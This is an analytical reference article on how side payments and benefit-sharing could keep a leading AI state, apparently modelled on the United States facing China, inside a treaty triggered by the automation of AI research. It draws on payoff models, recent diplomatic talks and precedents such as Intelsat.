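# Side payments and benefit-sharing to keep a leading AI state inside a triggered agreement

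## What a triggered agreement asks of the leading AI state

A triggered agreement is an agreement between states whose main obligations begin only when AI reaches a stated milestone, called the trigger. Until then the parties have few obligations, perhaps some reporting and inspections to check how near the milestone is. The trigger here is the automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems do most of the work of designing, training and testing their successors. Progress may speed up sharply at that point, because research is no longer limited by the number of human researchers and can use as many copies of an AI as a country has chips to run. A state might well accept limits at that stage but not earlier, since earlier limits would require it to give up a useful technology to guard against a danger that has not yet arrived.

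In the invented example used throughout, state A is ahead in AI and state B is six months behind. They sign a treaty under which, once AI does most AI research in either country, neither will allow a training run larger than the largest anyone has completed by then. A training run is the long computation, on many thousands of chips, that produces a new AI model. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models. A is the leading state, the one most likely to reach the most advanced AI first without an agreement. B is a laggard, a state behind the leader that could still race, disrupt the leader or refuse to join. Defection means breaking the treaty's limits or ceasing to deliver something promised under it, openly or in secret.

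### Why signing is cheap and complying is dear

A triggered agreement is attractive because states that would refuse a halt today may accept a conditional one. A's companies don't have to cancel anything on the day of signing, and the trigger may be years off or may never come. A also cannot be sure that it will still lead when the trigger is met, so a rule that looks like a burden on A could turn out to be a burden on B. The government that signs gains goodwill at once and may have left office before anyone has to comply.

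The same treaty looks very different to A at the trigger. Suppose A's research runs three times faster once AI does most of it, while B continues at the old pace until it reaches the same milestone six months later. In those six months, A makes progress that would have taken eighteen months at the old pace. B is still six months behind in time, but the capability gap between their systems has tripled. Under the treaty, A forgoes that wider lead. It probably also loses some of its existing lead, because the ceiling applies to both states and B can keep training up to it.

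The factor of three is made up, and the real speed-up could be much smaller if scarce chips or slow experiments hold research back. But even a smaller speed-up, if it brings the obligation into force, also increases what A must give up to comply, and by then A knows that it is the state that must give it up. A is also likely to know before anyone else that the agreement has been triggered, since the evidence is in its own laboratories, and it can keep quiet for a while.

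A might still stay in the agreement without being paid, because its government might judge that AI systems improving at that speed could escape their makers' control. If A instead thinks the danger is slight and the prize enormous, no payment that B could afford would keep it in. Payments matter between these extremes, when A would gain more by defecting than by staying in, but the difference is small enough for others to cover. The compliance condition is that A's payoff from staying in, including payments, is at least its expected payoff from defecting.

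### What counts as a side payment

A side payment is anything of value, such as money, tariff cuts or a supply of chips, given to a state in return for accepting or keeping an obligation that it would otherwise reject. Governments can also influence this decision in other ways, and the distinctions matter because the methods fail in different circumstances.

A sanction makes defection worse for a state, while a side payment makes compliance better. If B threatens A with a trade embargo and A complies, B spends nothing, but if B promises A a payment for complying, B has to pay it, possibly every year for as long as the halt lasts. But a sanction has to hurt A to work, and when the agreement is triggered, A may be the state that others are least able to hurt. The distinction is less clear once payments have begun, because stopping them punishes A much as a sanction would.

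A security guarantee is a promise to defend a state or to leave it alone. It can ease a state's fear of attack, but it does little to make up for the gains the state would forgo by stopping AI training. If B promised never to sabotage A's data centres, A would be just as tempted to keep training in them. Strong states also tend to give guarantees to weaker ones, whereas here the leading state would have to receive them.

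In a general appeal to shared risk, B or A's own scientists try to persuade A's government that racing is more dangerous than it thought, without offering it anything in return. When this works, it is the cheapest tool available. Even partial success helps, because a government that takes the danger more seriously will accept a smaller payment.

### Two designs: the paid halt and the shared lead

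Discussions of compensation in AI agreements often run together two designs in which the payment flows in opposite directions.

A paid halt adds a payment to the treaty described above. At the trigger, both states stop larger training runs, and B, perhaps with other states that fear the race, compensates A for giving up its lead. A would defect by training in secret, and B by failing to pay.

In a shared lead, A keeps developing AI under conditions such as outside inspection or safety tests before each larger training run, and B holds back in return for a share of what A's AI makes possible. The share can be benefit-sharing, which gives other states access to the economic or social gains from AI without much changing the balance of power. It can also extend to power-sharing, which gives them technology, military capability or decision rights that do change that balance. Either way, A complies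 largely by delivering the share, so it can defect without training anything, by ceasing to deliver. Access to a model over the internet, for example, is a revocable benefit, because A can withdraw it in an afternoon.

The shared lead helps keep B in the agreement. It can also keep A in, because caution is safer for the leader when the laggard does not race. Suppose A's engineers want a year to test a new system before they build the next. If B is racing six months behind, A must either skip half of the testing or let B overtake it. If B holds back, A can take the full year and still be ahead at the end. A may therefore find it worthwhile to give B a share in exchange for that time, even if it cares nothing for B's welfare.

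That bargain depends on two conditions, and either could fail. A must want the time, which means it must be worried about its own AI, and B must be able to take that time away. A is paying B not to resume racing, and B must still be able to restart its own programme if A stops delivering. If B falls so far behind that nobody in A's government fears it any longer, A has all the time it wants without paying and no selfish reason to continue. A paid halt has the opposite problem. A's lead shrinks while the halt lasts, and B may come to see little point in compensating a rival it has caught up with.

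So a proposal to "share the benefits" can be an offer to A or a demand on A, depending on its design, and arguments for one do not apply to the other. The best-known nuclear precedents are closer to the shared lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised civil nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, promised a share later.

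### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

The United States is in A's position and China in B's. American companies have the strongest AI models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The gap in chips is wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put China's effort to build its own chip industry "probably many years behind", as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent belongs to the administration that runs the export controls and has an interest in describing them as effective, so his estimate deserves some discount. For a triggered agreement, the gap in chips may matter more than the gap in models. Once AI does the research, a state's supply of chips determines how many AI researchers it can run. A lead of a few months in models could then widen quickly, and that is when state A in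 the example gives up the most by complying.

AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Whether that is close to the example's trigger, "most AI research", depends on what counts as research. Writing the code for an experiment is a different job from deciding which experiment to run, and a treaty with this trigger would have to say how to count each before anyone could tell whether the trigger had been met.

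The two governments do talk about AI. In September 2026 they discussed it for the first time within their regular economic and trade consultations, at a round held in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the leaders agreed to hold the dialogue regularly. One of the eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents. The American fact sheet has the same content but uses "super intelligence", the term President Donald Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".

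The incident channel is the closest thing in these documents to a trigger, because an event is supposed to prompt a response. But neither the event nor the response is well defined yet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public statements still gave no threshold, staffing or next step after an alert. In any case, the duty would be to notify the other side, which a state can do without slowing its AI development.

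American officials have been fairly open about why they want no more than this. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the leading state's basic objection, and he raised it before any trigger had fired. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also said the dialogue must not drift toward "global governance", in a statement quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, though it is also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain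 exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This understanding restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both states free to develop it as fast as they can. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work in practice.

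The Chinese account of the meeting is vaguer still. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, describes the outcome as an agreement on minimum guardrails. It would be unwise to rely much on that phrase, since neither the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne nor the Chinese readout uses it. On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

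It is unclear what happened to the exchange due in November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. As of 17 November, two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. Neither Bessent's remarks after the meeting nor the Chinese readout mentions a session of the dialogue or any result from one. The leaders' conversation may have replaced the exchange.

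The US and Chinese governments announced no side payment for restraint in AI in September or November. However, their present AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, where they have also been arranging tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American farm products. Negotiators who wanted to trade an AI obligation for an economic concession would not need a new forum, but so far they have kept the two subjects separate. Looser chip controls are probably the concession China would value most, yet three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms can rent in overseas data centres. The most advanced chip that China can buy under licence remains the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in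 Miami, where the tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce await a decision.

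## How large a payment would make compliance worth more than defection

Whether State A complies at the trigger depends on how much it values winning the race, how likely it is to win, and how likely the race is to end in disaster for everyone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) combines these quantities in one inequality. The report is about a proposed device on AI chips that would let a state prove how it uses them, but the inequality applies to any agreement that restrains two rival states.

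### The model without payments

Two states have an agreement, and each decides whether to comply or to break it in secret. When one state discovers a violation by the other, it drops the restrictions too and an open race follows. The payoffs depend on these quantities:

- **1** is the value to each state of the cooperative outcome, in which the balance of power stays roughly as it is and both avoid the main risks. It is the unit for everything else.
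- **U** is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If U is 2, the government values dominance twice as highly as continued cooperation.
- **p** is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe that ruins both sides, such as loss of control over AI or a great-power war. Both states then get 0.
- **P** is the chance that the state that defects first goes on to win. Between equals it is close to 0.5 if the other side notices quickly, and higher if the defector can build a lead first.

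Losing the race is also worth 0. A defector gets U only if the race doesn't end in catastrophe and it then wins, so its expected payoff is U(1−p)P. Compliance is better when this payoff is below 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U is 1.5 and p is 0.1. Defection is then worth more than compliance only if P is above 0.74, so a government would need odds of about three to one on winning before it broke the agreement. Both inputs are judgments. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between a state that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, for which U would be between 2 and 10, and a state content with what it has, for which U would be near 1. For p, they started from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and reasoned that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous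 than that. The threshold for P is very sensitive to U. If U is 2 and p is still 0.1, it falls to 0.56, and a modest head start is enough to make defection worth more than compliance.

Aarne and Petrie also write that compliance is safe whatever P is once p exceeds 1/U. This looks like a slip, because their inequality implies a threshold of 1 − 1/U. The two thresholds are equal when U is 2. When U is 3 and p is 0.4, p exceeds 1/U, but a state with more than a 56% chance of winning would still gain by breaking the agreement. The calculations below use the inequality.

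The same comparison applies to a state deciding whether to join, except that the leader starts with a higher P. Aarne and Petrie think joining could still be worthwhile for a state with an 80% chance of winning, but with the values in their own example, the race would be worth slightly more to that state (1.08) than the agreement (1). They mention that the laggard "could offer concessions" to raise the leader's cooperative payoff, but they don't ask how large the concessions would have to be, or whether the laggard would still want the agreement after making them.

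### Adding a payment

The extension in this part is this reference's own calculation. Suppose B pays A an amount t, in the same units, for as long as both comply. P is now A's chance of winning the race that would follow if the agreement failed, and B's chance is 1−P. Each state must do at least as well inside the agreement as in the race:

- for A, 1 + t ≥ U(1−p)P
- for B, 1 − t ≥ U(1−p)(1−P)

Adding the two conditions removes both t and P and leaves U(1−p) ≤ 2. Together, the two states get 2 if they cooperate and can expect U(1−p) if they race, because one of them wins U unless there is a catastrophe. As long as 2 is larger, some payment leaves both better off cooperating. A's lead affects who pays and how much, but not whether a deal exists, because it only changes how the two would divide the expected prize in a race.

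With U at 2 and p at 0.1, the expected prize is 1.8 and the room for a deal is always 0.2 wide, but it moves as A's lead grows:

| A's chance of winning (P) | A's payoff from racing | B's payoff from racing | Payments from B to A that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 1.26 | 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.44 to 0.64 |
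| 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.62 to 0.82 |

At P = 0.5, A complies without any payment. At P = 0.8, it needs at least 0.44, and B would pay up to 0.64.

This is a problem for a triggered agreement, because the states sign at one value of P in the table and have to comply at another. Suppose A and B sign when P is 0.6 and settle on a payment of 0.2. Both are better off than in a race. Then AI takes over most AI research, A's lead widens and P rises to 0.8. A now gets 1.2 from complying and expects 1.44 from racing, so it leaves, even though B would have paid more to keep it in. Setting the payment at 0.5 from the start doesn't help, because B would then have 0.5 left at signing and could expect 0.72 from a race. With these values, no fixed payment works across a change in P of more than about 0.11. The payment has to grow with the lead, and A has to lose it if it defects. A later section therefore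 looks at indexing and instalments.

The payments are also very large. A payment of 0.44 is 44% of the cooperative outcome's total value to B, and tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods would be worth far less. With Aarne and Petrie's lower U of 1.5, a leader at P = 0.8 needs only 0.08. Whether side payments are realistic therefore depends mostly on how much more the leader's government values dominance than a tolerable balance.

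If U is 3 and p is 0.1, the expected prize is 2.7 and no payment works. A leader at P = 0.8 would need a payment of 1.16, more than B has. Making the rivals more equal doesn't help, because at P = 0.5 each expects 1.35 from racing and neither can pay the other to comply. A deal becomes possible again only if p is at least 1 − 2/U, which is one third when U is 3 and 0.8 when U is 10.

Other states could relax this limit, because the 2 in the condition includes only the stakes of A and B. Countries that aren't racing would also suffer from a catastrophe, and perhaps from domination by the winner. If together they were willing to contribute 0.7, they could close the gap at U = 3, although each would prefer the others to pay.

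### Where the calculation is fragile

The extension assumes that the two states' chances of winning add up to 1, which is right for a race that both enter openly. But a state that defects in secret gets a head start, so A's chance if A cheats first and B's chance if B cheats first can add up to more than 1. With an expected prize of 1.8, the two sides can agree on a payment only if the total is at most 1.11. Optimism can also raise the total. If A's government puts its own chance at 0.8 and B's government puts B's chance at 0.4, the total is 1.2. A then asks for at least 0.44 and B offers at most 0.28, so the talks fail even though both are sincere. A also has a reason to exaggerate its lead to get a larger payment, and B may find the claim hard to check.

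Some value may also be lost in the transfer, whereas the calculation assumes that A gains every unit B gives up. If A values what it receives at only half of what B loses by giving it up, then with U at 2 and p at 0.1 a deal exists only while P is at most two thirds. The size of the lead then affects whether a deal exists, so one that was available at signing can be gone by the trigger. Other concessions, such as dropping a trade restriction, may be worth much more to A than B loses by making them, and enough of these could make a deal possible even when U(1−p) is above 2. But B can't easily supply a substitute for military superiority. If A's government wants that superiority from winning, B could match it only by accepting something close to defeat.

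Aarne and Petrie say that one of their most important simplifications is to value losing at 0, the same as catastrophe. They think, though, that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth L, the expected total from a race is (1−p)(U+L), and with U at 2 and p at 0.1, the room for a deal disappears once L exceeds about 0.22. So a deal is possible only if B fears defeat quite badly. Reassurance can therefore make a deal harder. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to avoid a preventive attack by signaling that it would not use a decisive advantage against its rival's sovereignty. A rival that believes the signal has less to fear from losing and so less reason to pay. But a state that really would hold back probably also gains less from winning, and a lower U widens the room for a deal.

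Catastrophe could also be much worse than 0, which is why *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) values it separately from losing to a rival. If both governments valued catastrophe at −3.5 or lower, a deal would become possible even with U at 3 and p at 0.1.

The two governments may also disagree about p, and A's estimate matters more. At U = 2 and P = 0.8, raising A's estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the smallest payment it will accept from 0.44 to 0.12. The same change in B's estimate raises the most B will pay only from 0.64 to 0.72. A's estimate has four times the effect because A expects four times as much from the race. If A estimated p at 0.375, it would comply without payment.

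U and p may also be linked. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast. That is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it, and when rivals would have the most reason to attack first. On this view a high U comes with a high p, so the case of U = 3 with p = 0.1, where no deal is possible, may not arise. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so it remains unclear whether p would reach the one third that a deal at U = 3 requires. Aarne and Petrie point to the opposite effect. A state that is far enough ahead could use part of its lead to develop AI more carefully, which would lower p. With U at 2.2, a fall in p from 0.1 to 0.05 would eliminate the room for a deal. The second effect seems more worrying at the trigger, because a widening lead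 may convince A's government that it can race safely.

In practice, defection comes in degrees. Aarne and Petrie mention refusing a single inspection, deploying an unverified model and researching ways around the chip controls. If payments stop only after a proven, serious violation, A has a reason to commit smaller ones and keep collecting, but if they stop at the first suspicion, B has an excuse not to pay.

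### What other models of the race imply for payments

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, drops the assumption that the loser gets nothing. In its model, two identical countries choose between a cautious and an accelerated pace in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic and military importance. The country that builds AGI first gets a large payoff, and the other gets a smaller, positive one. If either accelerates, both bear a cost that represents the risk of disaster.

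In an example of the model with invented numbers, the country that comes first gets 10, the other gets 2, and the shared cost is 2. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival comes first 20% of the time. If both are cautious, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 8.4 minus the shared cost, or 6.4, so it accelerates. Its rival reasons the same way, so both accelerate and expect 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

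A payment can change this result. If the winner must give the loser 1, the payoffs become 9 and 3, and accelerating alone yields 5.8, so the best reply to caution is caution. A tenth of the winner's payoff is enough here because the payment narrows the gap between winning and losing, which is the reason to accelerate. But mutual acceleration also remains stable, since neither country wants to be cautious alone. The winner also has to pay after it has won, when the loser may no longer have any way to force it to.

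In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version of the game, countries earn smaller returns in the rounds before AGI arrives, and a higher return on caution can also sustain cooperation. In the original example, where accelerating alone gains 0.4, caution has to return about 0.04 more than acceleration in each round if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is 10%. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be 0.4, so the required extra return rises about ninefold as AGI gets closer. Identical countries can't provide it by paying each other, because whatever one gains the other loses, and both face the same temptation to accelerate. The extra return would have to come from outside or from something the two produce together.

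RAND's other model, in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repetition. Mutual cooperation between the United States and China gives the highest economic growth, yet the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" from AI breakthroughs and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. The extra growth from cooperation could in principle fund a side payment, but the payment would have to outweigh the gain from sabotaging a rival that holds back. The threat of sabotage can also reduce the payment needed. If B can damage A's programme badly enough to cut P from 0.8 to 0.65, with U at 2 and p at 0.1, the smallest payment A will accept falls from 0.44 to 0.17.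 But sabotage may also raise p, since it can lead to war.

Who should pay whom depends on whether the agreement preserves the leader's advantage. In Aarne and Petrie's model, cooperation gives both states the same payoff, so a leader gives up its advantage by joining and wants compensation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes instead that a mutual pause freezes the lead. Each country keeps the share of strategic control it would have expected from a race, while both avoid some of the risk and cost of racing. A leader with a large share is then fairly content, and the follower is more likely to cheat.

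Gan's model is mainly about inspection. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme started later catches up faster and the other side has less time to respond. Deterring such a programme takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, which is illustrative and not an estimate, the two countries have equal shares and cooperation can last until month 18.9. If the leader's share is 60%, cooperation can last only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less from cooperation and more from a successful breakout.

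Gan includes no side payments, but one can be added to these figures. Suppose the leader has a 60% share and pays the follower 0.4 at the end of the pause if both have complied. That is about 14% of the leader's cooperative payoff before monitoring costs. By this report's calculation, cooperation can then last until about month 18. A payment from the follower to the leader would shorten the agreement. The leader may therefore need to pay the follower under an agreement that preserves the lead, as Gan's mutual pause does, whereas the follower may need to pay the leader under one that erases it.

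*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for degrees of restraint. Its model has two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm can develop AI at any speed between zero and a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk generally grows with the gap. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

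When risk is low, the firms race, and no stable outcome has both pacing, meaning keeping pace with safety, indefinitely. When risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, but pacing is better for both firms and the difficulty is reaching that outcome. When risk is high, pacing is still stable and permanent racing is not. In the low-risk case, two firms that start level both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither gains by paying the other to slow down. This corresponds to U(1−p) above 2, and only an outsider's money could change it.

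A payment could be useful when one firm is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and then the two advance together. The model has no transfers, so the leader is not paid for giving up its lead, and it prefers to keep racing if safety is too far behind. If the follower paid the leader to wait, the leader would prefer waiting in more cases.

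Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. During the delay, a firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead that its rival never closes. With intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the delay is below some limit. With the growth and discount rates from one of their examples, and a constant risk of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety, their formula gives a limit of 0.20 of the model's time units when the risk is 0.7 per unit of time, and 0.61 when it is 0.9, so firms that face a higher risk can tolerate slower detection. A related paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds a sharper threshold in a simple version of its model, where monitoring at or below a certain level allows an outcome in which both firms race until disaster is certain.

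When slow detection gives both sides an equal incentive to cheat, a payment from one to the other lowers the recipient's incentive but raises the payer's. In the extended Aarne and Petrie model, suppose that U is 2, p is 0.1 and each state would have a 60% chance of winning if it cheated first. Each expects 1.08 from cheating and 1 from complying. Other states could close this gap by paying A and B 0.08 each for as long as both comply. Alternatively, the parties could fund inspections fast enough to reduce each side's chance of winning to 55%, and both would then comply without being paid.

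## What states could share, and the schemes proposed for sharing it

The previous section measured payments in units of the cooperative outcome. An actual payment could be money, chips, software or a say in decisions. Writers on AI mostly discuss such payments as benefit-sharing, which Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* as "efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader ...". The definition leaves open whether the giver gets anything in return, so it covers both charity and bargains.

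Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing. Some people want to speed up growth in poorer countries, where fewer people have the computers and reliable internet access that AI requires. Others want technological self-determination, meaning that a country can develop and regulate AI itself without depending on foreign suppliers. The third motive is geopolitical, and it is the only one under which sharing is a side payment. A leading state may share to secure a market for its companies, an ally's help with export controls, wider acceptance of safety standards, or a rival's decision not to race.

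The motives can conflict. An American official who wants influence may see the programme's purpose as making other countries rely on American models, which a government that wants self-determination sees as a drawback. If the leading state later broke its promise, countries that had planned around the benefits could end up more dependent than before.

The report by Dennis and colleagues is mostly about low- and middle-income countries, but it also considers rivals. If the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might share some benefits with competitors, under conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. Those competitors would be in a position close to state B's in the shared lead, except that here the United States has already pulled far ahead and has little left to fear from them.

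States can share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money earned from those systems. Clare, Manning and Dennis compare these options in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, an article that shares its title with a longer work. Money gives recipients the most freedom but is hard to organise. Access is easier to arrange, though someone has to guard against misuse. Sharing resources does the most for a country's independence, but it can spread dangerous technology and may slow progress at the frontier. They count slower progress as a drawback, but it would be the aim of a paid halt.

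### When a benefit becomes power

Whether a gift counts as benefit-sharing or power-sharing depends on its size, who receives it and what the treaty forbids. A billion dollars would hardly affect the military position of a state like B. A trillion dollars would buy many chips, power stations and weapons, though a ceiling on training runs could stop B from using the money to build more capable AI. An irrevocable share of AI revenue can begin as benefit-sharing and become power-sharing simply because the industry grows. If AI replaced most human labour, one per cent of the industry's revenue could finance an army.

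Giving B access to a model over the internet seems to carry little risk before the trigger, because A can monitor each request, refuse some of them and close the account. Giving B computing power to run models, but not to train them, seems similarly safe. Both become riskier at the trigger, when B could use either to run AI systems as researchers for its own programme. A could block requests about AI research, but it would then withhold the use that B might value most.

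Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, so giving them to a rival is power-sharing. Missile defence is harder to classify because it protects people and threatens nobody directly, but a state with a working shield has less reason to fear retaliation, which could upset the nuclear balance with A or with a third country. A veto over the deployment of A's models is a decision right, and it gives B real power only if A cannot get around it.

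Three properties determine how far B can rely on each of these:

| What A gives B | Can A withdraw it? | Can B tell that it has arrived? | Is it still worth something if A gains overwhelming power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Not once B has moved it out of A's reach | Yes | Partly, through what B has bought with it |
| Irrevocable share of AI revenue | Not legally, but A can stop the yearly transfers | Only if B can inspect the companies' accounts | Only if B can still enforce its claim |
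| Model access over the internet | Yes, within hours | Yes, though B may not notice if A substitutes a weaker model | No |
| Model weights | No | Yes, by running and testing the model | Some, until the model is obsolete |
| Computing power for running models | Yes, if the chips are in A's data centres | Yes | Very little |
| Missile defence | Not the hardware, but A can stop repairs and updates | Partly, since only an attack fully tests it | Possibly a lot, if it works against A's new weapons |
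| Veto over deployment | A can ignore it | Only if B can see what A deploys | Only if B can physically block a deployment |

Model weights do best overall because A cannot take them back, B can check them, and they keep some value whatever happens later. But they are also among the things A would least like to give a rival.

### Why the safe gifts are weak

The last column matters most in a shared lead, because the arrangement lets A go on to win. With the values used earlier (U = 2, p = 0.1), a race is worth 0.36 to B when A's chance of winning is 0.8. B will therefore hold back only if it expects a share worth at least 0.36 after A wins. If B thinks A is only 50% likely to deliver, A has to promise 0.72. If B thinks the chance is below 18%, it would prefer to race even if A promised its entire prize of 2.

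This puts A in a difficult position. The gifts that cost it little power are mostly ones that it can withdraw, so B has good reason to discount them. The gifts that B could rely on, such as weights, working defences or physical control over deployment, take away part of what made the lead valuable to A. They might also tempt B to race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which shared technology narrows the gap and draws a laggard into a race that it would otherwise have avoided. (A later section compares sharing money with sharing knowledge.)

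A could share something in between, such as a model built for one purpose like medical research, an older general model, or a current one that runs slowly. But each restriction that makes sharing safer for A also makes the model less useful to B. If B is six months behind, a model that A built a year ago is worse than what B already has, though it could be a large gain for a country with no advanced AI industry. This may be the main reason benefit-sharing suits states that are far behind much better than it suits the one rival whose restraint A most needs.

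Access can also be made more durable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers two ways for a US-led alliance to share its most advanced model. The alliance could let users abroad reach the model directly over the internet, or transfer it to a licensed organisation in a partner state, which would serve local users. Once that organisation has a copy, the leading state can no longer end the service simply by closing accounts. But inspectors would have to watch the organisation to stop it from copying the model or retraining it for dangerous uses. A might trust an ally with such a copy, but B is the state most likely to want to reverse-engineer it.

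*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026), a paper by policy researchers for the G7 governments, calls for "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. Enforcement would need a penalty that the leading state still cared about, which is hardest to find after the trigger. Escrow and payment in instalments, which a later section examines, might help.

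### Early schemes: the windfall clause and "Chips for Peace"

Judging by their texts, most schemes for sharing AI's benefits seem to aim to attract states that are behind, but some early proposals did not involve any bargain between states.

Under the windfall clause, proposed in 2020, an AI company would promise to give part of its profits to the common good if those profits became an extraordinarily large share of the economy. A company gives up little by promising this while the windfall remains unlikely, much as a state gives up little by signing a triggered agreement before the trigger. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* objects to relying entirely on redistribution after the wealth has become concentrated.

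Timing is another problem for a triggered agreement. Under a paid halt, A's companies stop before building the systems that would have produced the windfall, so there may be nothing to distribute. Under a shared lead, the money arrives only after A's companies have succeeded, when B can no longer do much about a broken promise. In either case, any money goes to the world rather than to A. The clause could still make A's success less frightening to others, which might reduce their reasons to race, but a company's pledge doesn't bind its government.

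"Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024, is closer to a treaty. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civil nuclear technology, whose record a later section covers. A coalition of states, probably under US leadership, would regulate AI at home and keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to outsiders. Members would share AI's benefits to compensate each other for the burden of regulation. The leading state gains partners who help keep dangerous models away from others, so it has some reason to stay as long as it values that help. In return it shares access that it largely controls, and it can stay ahead throughout. But if it had to give up a growing lead at the trigger, this help would probably not compensate it.

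*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would pool money from member states and development programmes to acquire or build AI systems and distribute them to people whom the market serves badly. More speculatively, it could also reduce instability between states by giving them a legitimate way to obtain powerful AI. A state that can get what it wants from the Collaborative has less need to race, but this applies mainly to states that cannot build the most advanced systems themselves.

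### Intelsat and a project modelled on it

The leading state shared voluntarily in Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes how the United States could have built the system alone but chose to sign interim agreements in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital and paid for the satellite service. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to inventions and technical data, and a chance to win contracts if their companies offered competitive terms.

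The United States kept most of the control, and an American company managed the system. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5% as new members joined. On important decisions, it needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block such a decision indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

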